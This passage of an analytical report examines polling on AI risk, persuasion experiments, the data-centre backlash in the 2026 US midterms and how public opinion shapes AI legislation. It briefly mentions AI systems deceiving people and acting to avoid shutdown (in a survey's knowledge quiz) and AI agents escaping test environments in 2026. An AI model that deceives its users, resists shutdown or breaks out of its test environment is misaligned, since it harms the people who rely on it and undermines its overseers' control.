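The share of people who think AI is moving too fast, 71 percent in the May poll, depends partly on which answers a poll offers. The May poll had no "not sure" option. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported that 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 22 percent said the pace was about right and 1 percent said it was too slow. The remaining 12 percent presumably chose an unsure option. Among people who gave an opinion, 74 percent said "too quickly", slightly more than in May, so the apparent six-point drop probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. The figure was 59 percent in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

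Offering a middle option changes the results even more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent said more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39 percent thought AI did more harm than good, 9 percent thought it did more good, and 52 percent chose a third option, that it did equal amounts of both. The questions also differ in scope, since Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about society, but a clear majority for "more harm" seems to depend on leaving out the middle option.

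Some sponsors also want a particular result. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Before answering, participants read a description of "superhuman AI" that could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but few participants had probably thought about such systems before, so they were largely reacting to the description.

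Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports in its summary that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The condition makes it easy to agree, because hardly anyone wants to build a dangerous machine before it is safe. The same answer can also come from someone who expects the proof next year, and so wants a short delay, and from someone who thinks proof is impossible, and so effectively wants a ban.

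The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested different wordings on 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Across eight questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The wording may have raised support. The "standards" option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Still, a majority favored oversight on every question, and the polls by Quinnipiac and Annenberg also found large majorities who wanted the government to do more. The polls are therefore better evidence that people want regulation than of how many do.

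### Agreeing to a pause and choosing one

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of participants supported both. Some may see a pause as the first step towards regulation, but others may agree with anything that sounds cautious. The participants who knew least about AI gave answers that are harder to reconcile. They preferred an immediate pause to almost every other approach, yet 39 percent of them also supported unrestricted development.

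Agreeing to a pause in a survey costs nothing. The participant doesn't have to wait longer for a medical treatment, see their pension fund lose money or worry that China will get ahead. They also don't have to say whether they would prefer something else. A forced choice fixes that last problem by making people choose between two policies they might both like. The AI Policy Institute's results show how much this matters:

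| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

The temporary ban in these questions covered systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, much like the pause that 64 percent supported in the earlier survey. Most voters chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent did when they could choose standards instead. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The ban would also cover systems that are more powerful than today's but less capable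 than people, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 82 and 21 percent.

This is good evidence that most Americans would rather manage AI than stop it. Eom and colleagues also found that 61 percent supported AI research, and only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. But a supporter of a ban can answer that the choice between standards and a ban assumes the standards would work. A voter who came to believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe might choose differently. And if Congress never passes standards, the actual choice is the one in the third row of the table, where the ban wins easily.

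Forced choices show which policy people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. The AI Policy Institute helped address this by pairing most of its options with the strongest objection to them. A harder test would be to ask whether people would still want the pause if, for example, it delayed a cancer drug by two years or China kept going. The Argument found that, despite their fears, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI, which again suggests that people support strong limits once they can see what AI does.

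Many opponents of data centres want to avoid burdens on themselves, so their opposition does not necessarily mean they would make sacrifices to restrict AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of people who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64 percent gave water use. Those people might be satisfied if the company built the centre in another state and trained the same model there.

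### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, and the Chinese public seems much more enthusiastic. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of participants in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. The question was about products, and a person can like a chatbot but still fear superintelligence. Online surveys in China also reach mainly educated city-dwellers, who may be careful about criticising something their government promotes.

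If the difference is real, Chinese leaders face little public pressure to slow down. American voters could then restrain both governments only if Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe themselves, as in the earlier example where the public punishes only one of two rivals for racing.

### Whether people who know more worry more

Concern about AI rises with self-rated knowledge. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people can be wrong about how much they know, so the Future of Life Institute tested its survey participants by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79 percent considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers.

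This evidence that understanding leads to caution is weaker than it looks, because the test partly measured caution itself. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and can already act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read warnings about AI would get these right, and someone who thought the warnings exaggerated would probably get them wrong. High scorers were also older and better educated. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46 percent, supported unrestricted development. Many of them may work in technology and have a stake in it.

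Using AI seems to affect people differently from reading about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. People may grow less worried as they use AI, or worried people may avoid it. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

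### What happens when people hear the argument

Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers decide who hears the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, a set of three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

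In Hoes and Gilardi's first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The change was small, but participants had read for only a minute or two. All the groups still considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

A talk by someone who believes the argument might do more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely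 unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the change depended on how familiar they already were with the argument:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

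The pattern makes sense because an argument should affect people less if they have already heard it. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to mean much. But the study has no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The participants had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was about 50 percent, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5 percent. Some may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous.

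A poll that Grace's group calls "small and scrappy" suggests that newcomers can just as easily move the other way. In the poll, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance of an AI disaster, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the first round they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. The group eventually suspected that the counterarguments printed under each argument were the cause. When it removed them, estimates rose slightly.

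One of the eleven arguments was a control. A reader commenting on the results called it a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music production, but not a compelling one that AI threatens human existence. Yet people responded to it much as they did to the real arguments. At least some of the change in answers in surveys like this may therefore come from being asked the same question twice, or from wanting to be agreeable.

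None of these studies checked back with participants weeks later, so nobody knows whether the effects last. National opinion has moved in both directions in Gallup's surveys, where the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The experiments also measured mostly beliefs. Someone who raises their estimate of the danger by 12 points can still vote based on food prices, as The Argument's poll suggests.

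### Fear of extinction and fear for one's job

Campaigners have tested which warnings best move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement. They say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential trends grow, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own experience. The version published by the Centre for Future Generations, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, reports a test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction performed worst in every demographic group.

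The writers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have practical experience but also a reason to defend their own strategy. Reacting well to a message is also much easier than joining a campaign. Still, the result fits the history of the baby teeth, which alarmed parents more than any calculation about nuclear war did.

A campaign built on fear for jobs might win a tax on automation or money for retraining, which would do little about superintelligence. A government could protect every existing job and still let companies train a system that nobody can control. The campaign could also demand measures that address both job loss and superintelligence, such as independent testing before release, but its supporters might lose interest once they felt their jobs were secure.

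### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings have long complained that the warnings make people forget the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test this, and found no consistent evidence for it. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause present harms. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

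People's attention may be less limited than critics assume, at least for the few minutes a survey takes. But the critics' complaint is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the experiments don't settle how extinction warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention. A minister with twenty officials can't assign all of them to both problems, even if voters worry about both.

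### Deliberation

Surveys measure what people think after a few seconds, while citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to show what they would think after studying an issue. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most were willing to let chatbots act like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. This result is useful for product design, but it doesn't show how people would choose between slower AI development and faster cures.

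Citizens' assemblies on AI, which Landemore has proposed, could supply better evidence. For example, a randomly chosen group could hear Bengio and LeCun debate the risk of extinction, question both, and then say how long a delay they would accept and what they would give up for it. Comparing their answers with those of a similar group that heard no debate would show whether it changed people's minds, and a second survey six months later would show whether the change lasted. AI Impacts' experience suggests that hearing both sides may leave people less worried than hearing only one.

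### Fatalism

People who learn that AI is dangerous could give up if they conclude that nobody can stop it. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives this worry some support. Among people with high knowledge scores, 77 percent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, compared with 54 percent of low scorers. Only 15 percent of high scorers thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it. In Fox News polls, only 39 percent of Americans trusted the government to regulate AI properly in 2023, and 36 percent did in 2026.

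But Bryson Gillette also found that people with high scores were *more* likely to support strong regulation. They expected to lose but told a pollster they still wanted to try. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fatalism argument, in which people who expect defeat stop wanting to prevent it. It is weaker evidence of whether they would give up free time for a campaign they expected to fail. Expecting failure may be why some voters who think extinction is likely don't list AI among their priorities.

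### Party politics

More attention to AI could also make it a partisan issue, and many voters would then adopt their party's view. So far, opinions about the danger itself hardly differ by party. Eom and colleagues found that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. The AI Policy Institute found that 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported a formal safety review. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in July which party they agreed with on AI policy, 23 percent said the Republicans, 22 percent the Democrats and 51 percent neither. On the environment, only 24 percent said neither.

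Democrats and Republicans already differ widely on some questions about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49 percent of Democrats but only 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. With Trump in office, that question is partly about him, so some Republicans may have been defending the president rather than the technology. The gap in Annenberg's results had not grown since the spring, when the Republican figure was five points lower and the Democratic figure three points lower.

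These surveys came before Sanders introduced his ban and before Trump publicly rejected a slowdown. If voters come to see restraint as Sanders's cause, Republicans who now support testing could turn against it. A campaign can reduce this risk by recruiting leaders from both parties, which may be one reason the signers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence included Steve Bannon.

### Warnings that seem false

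People may stop listening to warnings if the predicted disaster doesn't arrive, even if the warnings are accurate. Suppose researchers correctly say every year that there is a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twelve months. The chance that five years pass without one is 77 percent. After five warnings and no catastrophe, many people would conclude that the researchers had been wrong all along.

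Gallup's figures are consistent with warnings about AI having lost some credibility. Researchers and company leaders issued dramatic warnings in 2023, no catastrophe followed, and by 2025 fewer people thought AI did more harm than good. But people were also finding AI useful over those two years, which may explain the fall equally well. Negative opinion rebounded in 2026, so any loss of trust wasn't permanent. Warnings stay credible more easily if they include smaller predictions that people can check, such as that AI agents will break out of test environments. When agents did this in 2026, people had a reason to take the larger warnings more seriously.

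### Leaders who learn how powerful AI is

Awareness could backfire most seriously if leaders learn how powerful AI could be and race harder. Warnings about superintelligence suggest both that it might kill everyone and that whoever controlled it would be enormously powerful. In the earlier example of two rivals, a government that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too once the danger passed about 13 percent. If a warning also convinced the government that the prize for racing alone was worth 150 points instead of 100, it would keep racing until the danger reached about 26 percent. Raising its estimate of the danger from 10 to 20 percent would then no longer be enough to stop it.

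Szilard's warning about a German atomic bomb had this effect. The evidence is less clear for AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment. It suggests more simply that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. This seems right for most investors, who could see the product for themselves. It is less convincing for founders such as Amodei, who builds frontier AI partly because he fears what authoritarian states would do with it.

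The public shows a milder version of the same response. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65 percent of people with high knowledge scores thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, compared with 53 percent of those with low scores. The gap was much larger, at 31 points, on whether extinction was a reason not to develop it. Leaders may weigh these reasons differently, because voters are more likely to blame them for losing a race than to credit them with preventing a disaster.

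## Whether public opinion changes AI policy

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans wanted tighter rules for AI, but few ranked it among the issues that would decide their vote. Political scientists have long studied what governments do in that situation. Their findings suggest some predictions about AI, and recent American decisions provide a rough test of them.

### When governments do what people want

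In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies. Opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and the effect was stronger on issues that people cared about more. But researchers mostly study issues prominent enough to have polls. Burstein argued in a 2006 article that this makes estimates of the public's influence too high, because on many bills before Congress most people have no opinion.

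In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared whether 1,779 proposed policy changes were adopted with the views of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and major interest groups. The views of the affluent and of organised groups, especially business groups, helped predict what the government did. Once Gilens and Page took those into account, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. They also found that the American system resists change of any kind. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 percent of the time.

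Other scholars think Gilens and Page understated the influence of ordinary people. Peter Enns replied in 2015 that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so the middle often gets its way whichever group the government listens to. Omar Bashir showed that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained little of the variation in outcomes and could easily miss influence by average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent won 53 percent of those disputes and the middle won 47 percent. These replies suggest that the claim that ordinary voters have no influence is too strong, but they don't show that passing a new law is any easier.

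Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on government spending. In his model, people's demand for more of a policy equals the amount they want minus the amount they think they already have. More than half of Americans wanted higher defence spending in 1980. After Reagan's build-up began, that share fell steeply within a few years, although many people's idea of the right amount may not have changed.

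### What the research predicts for AI

Burstein's findings suggest that politicians will follow public opinion on AI only loosely while so few people base their votes on it. They will probably respond faster to opinion on data centres, because people can see them.

If Gilens and Page are right about business groups, limits on AI are likely to fail when the industry is united against them and do better when it is divided. Opponents of any new law also have an advantage, because they can stop it by winning at just one stage of the legislative process.

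The thermostat model predicts that demand for AI regulation will grow as the technology advances and governments do little. It also implies that a weak law could satisfy the demand for a strong one. Suppose people want regulation at 70 on a scale of 100 and think they have 20, so their demand for more is 50. A new law raises actual regulation to 30, but its sponsors describe it so favorably that people think it is at 60. Demand for more falls to 10, even though actual regulation is still 40 points below what people want.

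### California's vetoed bill and its successors

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

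Three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favoured the bill, found that between 59 and 70 percent of Californians supported it. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it in hostile terms and found 28 percent support. Few people had followed the bill closely enough not to be swayed by how the questions were worded. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

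Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new liability for disasters. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

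Public support for regulation was high before both of Newsom's decisions, so it can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The division within the industry explains more. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval after winning amendments, but it endorsed SB 53. SB 53 also required much less, and a panel of experts that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended similar transparency rules. Public support may have given Wiener a reason to try again, but companies and experts had more influence over the content of the legislation.

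These laws make frontier AI development easier to watch. Neither sets a limit on its pace or on how capable a model may become.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Much of the industry wanted this, and polls commissioned by opponents found that most voters did not. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

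Senators felt less strongly than the lopsided result suggests. The measure had influential supporters until a compromise on its wording collapsed the night before, and its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then voted to remove it. Republican governors and state attorneys general had campaigned against it to protect their own powers, and several senators were mainly worried about its effect on laws covering children's safety or musicians' voices. Still, the popular side beat a well-funded industry on an issue that decided hardly anyone's vote in elections. This time the industry was asking for a new law, so the difficulty of passing anything through Congress worked against it.

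Supporters of the measure failed again in late 2025, when they tried to add a similar one to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted without Congress. Fortune (2025) reports that in December he signed an order seeking to limit state restrictions on AI, a day after telling technology executives that his administration was committed to "total dominance in technology". A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. Fortune also reports the first signs of a backlash in that November's local elections, in which many voters objected to data centres.

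### Two funding networks

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two networks of political funds had tried to influence what the new members would do about AI, and both had money from the technology industry. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, describes the contest as one slice of the AI industry against another. Most of the totals below come from NDTV Profit:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
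|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules |
| Some of its backers | Amodei, Anthropic | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41 |

Anthropic itself gave money to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were undecided when NDTV Profit published these totals.

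Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are very weak evidence of which network had more influence. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates were in seats their party wins 95 percent of the time and the other eight had an even chance, they would win 42 races on average without any help, one more than they did win. A network that backed only candidates in close contests would win fewer races, even if its money helped them more. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing each candidate's result with the likely result without it.

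Neither network spent much in the races that decided control of Congress. Five days before the election, The Intercept published an analysis of campaign filings, relayed by HR NEWS, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a fund linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million defending Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

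Money spent on a safe seat can still be useful, because the winner will be in Congress and may remember who helped. According to NDTV Profit, access to lawmakers matters most to a group that wants to block or weaken a law. But candidates don't always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

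### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. The network spent about $8 million against him, which looked like a warning to anyone else who might regulate AI.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, so the side that wanted regulation had more money. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Bores had 35 percent and the winner, Micah Lasher, had 39.1. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a fund backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. The four-point gap is small enough that the attacks might have decided the race, but so might any of Lasher's other advantages. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as the AI industry's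 enemy.

The industry also lost donor support because of its victory. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

### What voters told the exit polls

The most quoted evidence about voters' motives comes from the NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in that poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new one in their community. NDTV Profit cites NBC's finding that two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than it would help.

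CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the research firm SSRS conducted the exit polls for a group of news organisations that included the major television networks, according to *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

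Fifty-six percent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, but they could give the same answer about as many issues as they liked, and nearly nine in ten said it about the cost of living. The issue looks much less important in polls that make people choose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, the subject came 10th out of 11, ahead of only climate change.

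Both results can be true, but Burstein's research suggests that politicians pay more attention to issues people would change their vote over, and the exit poll didn't measure that.

### Votes against data centres

Voters made policy directly through ballot measures. They voted against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Some measures were bans or temporary moratoriums, while others only changed zoning or required approval for each project. One in Kansas banned a type of battery storage. More than half of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the near-unanimous result is weaker evidence about the rest of the country than it looks.

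Public opinion had quickly turned against data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly split, with 44 percent in support. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community.

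Politicians moved with them, as Burstein would expect on a visible issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

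### A mandate, or a vote about prices and the president

Some Democrats see the election as a mandate to restrain AI. Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Miller and colleagues. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, thinks politicians of both parties will have to criticise the technology industry by 2028. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked his Republican opponent over tax breaks for data centres and won a Senate seat.

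Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismisses this as "wish-casting". He told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and his economy. CBS News (2026) drew much the same conclusion from its exit poll. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports results from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 people. About four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

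How Republicans voted supports Kovacevich. CBS News found that most of them opposed a data centre in their own area, but they mostly voted for Republican candidates anyway. For these people, at least, the issue wasn't important enough to change their vote. Abbott's defeat also suggests that changing sides on the issue wasn't enough for a Republican to win, though Hinojosa could say that Abbott changed too late and didn't mean it.

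In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after taking party and ideology into account. That is some evidence for the first reading. But people often adopt the opinions of a party they already prefer, and by August many Democrats were campaigning against data centres.

Most likely, Trump and prices decided the election, and data centres helped Democrats in a few places by giving voters something to blame for their electricity bills. The danger of an AI catastrophe seems to have mattered even less. Some candidates did raise it, including Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, who said in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. But voters who say AI will harm society may be thinking of jobs, schools or fraud, and the published exit-poll figures can't separate those fears from a fear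 of extinction.

After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of angering voters over AI than of the industry's spending. If enough members believe that voters are the greater threat, they may support stricter rules even if few votes really depend on AI. But the evidence they have seen is mostly about data centres, so they may conclude that they only need to deal with those. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) also reports that Democratic voters agree about Trump but disagree about which issues matter most.

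### Whether anger about data centres can limit frontier AI

A movement against data centres could slow frontier AI even if its members never think about superintelligence, because AI companies need those buildings. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) suggests the backlash could slow America in the AI race. Carson called Hinojosa's victory "truly earth-shaking" for AI because so much of the construction is in Texas.

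The delay might be small. Suppose the computing power available to frontier developers would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective computing power would then grow 7.5-fold a year and take about 2.3 years to increase a hundredfold. If local opposition cut the growth in computing power to twofold a year, the same increase would take about 2.6 years, a delay of three or four months. The delay would be longer if construction almost stopped, but companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion that Google has announced in Malaysia. Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build overseas, which might keep more computing power at home but would also put pressure on reluctant communities.

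A second possibility is that people who start by opposing a data centre go on to support limits on AI itself. CBS News found that the two opinions are connected, since people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres. But when the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. (Far more people chose electricity costs when Quinnipiac's pollsters asked about them directly, so the exact shares depend heavily on the method.)

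Companies and governments can resolve most of these complaints without making AI any safer. They can use less water, build further from houses and pay for their own power stations. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the White House had asked companies to sign a pledge to protect electricity customers, and that Trump had ordered data centres to pay energy dividends to nearby communities. These steps evidently came too late or offered too little to satisfy voters before the election. If later steps work, the thermostat model predicts that opposition will fall, even though the frontier models will be just as dangerous.

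Local anger over data centres is probably most useful as a bargaining position. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, far more voters accepted a local data centre if it came with AI rules. A state could offer permits only to companies that accept outside evaluators or stronger security for their models. Companies need sites badly enough that some would probably agree. A town council couldn't judge whether a frontier model was safe, but it could require a certificate from someone who can. No state is known to have tried this with frontier safety rules. Campaigners who only want the data centre stopped may also see the bargain as a betrayal.

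### What Congress has done

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

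Narrower bills have not produced a federal law on frontier AI either. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. After AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The accidents increased the pressure for legislation, but companies changed their practices long before any new federal law.

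The Democratic majorities that take office in January will have only a little more room to act. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a superintelligence ban the day after the election, but a ban that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes.

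The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. Hearings could force companies to reveal accidents or internal disagreements, which might increase public demand for a law. The Cato Institute expects the two parties to agree more easily on chatbots and children's safety. It also expects more laws from the states, where legislators have introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. Potential presidential candidates have begun publishing AI plans, which suggests that they expect the issue to matter more in 2028.

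### A British promise

Laws are unusually easy to block in the United States, so Britain is a useful comparison. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour then won a large majority in the House of Commons, which usually allows a government to pass the laws it wants. British parties also face strict limits on campaign spending.

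The public seemed to want regulation too. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72 percent of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But two years after the election, the government had not introduced the promised bill on powerful models. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it partly to align with the Trump administration, and that they also hoped AI companies would invest in Britain.

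The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament made that a crime in 2025. Victims of deepfakes had campaigned for the change, voters could easily picture the harm, and Britain risked little investment by acting alone. The promise about frontier AI had none of these advantages. Low salience and competitive pressure probably explain why the government kept only the deepfake promise, which filibusters, vetoes and campaign money can't explain.
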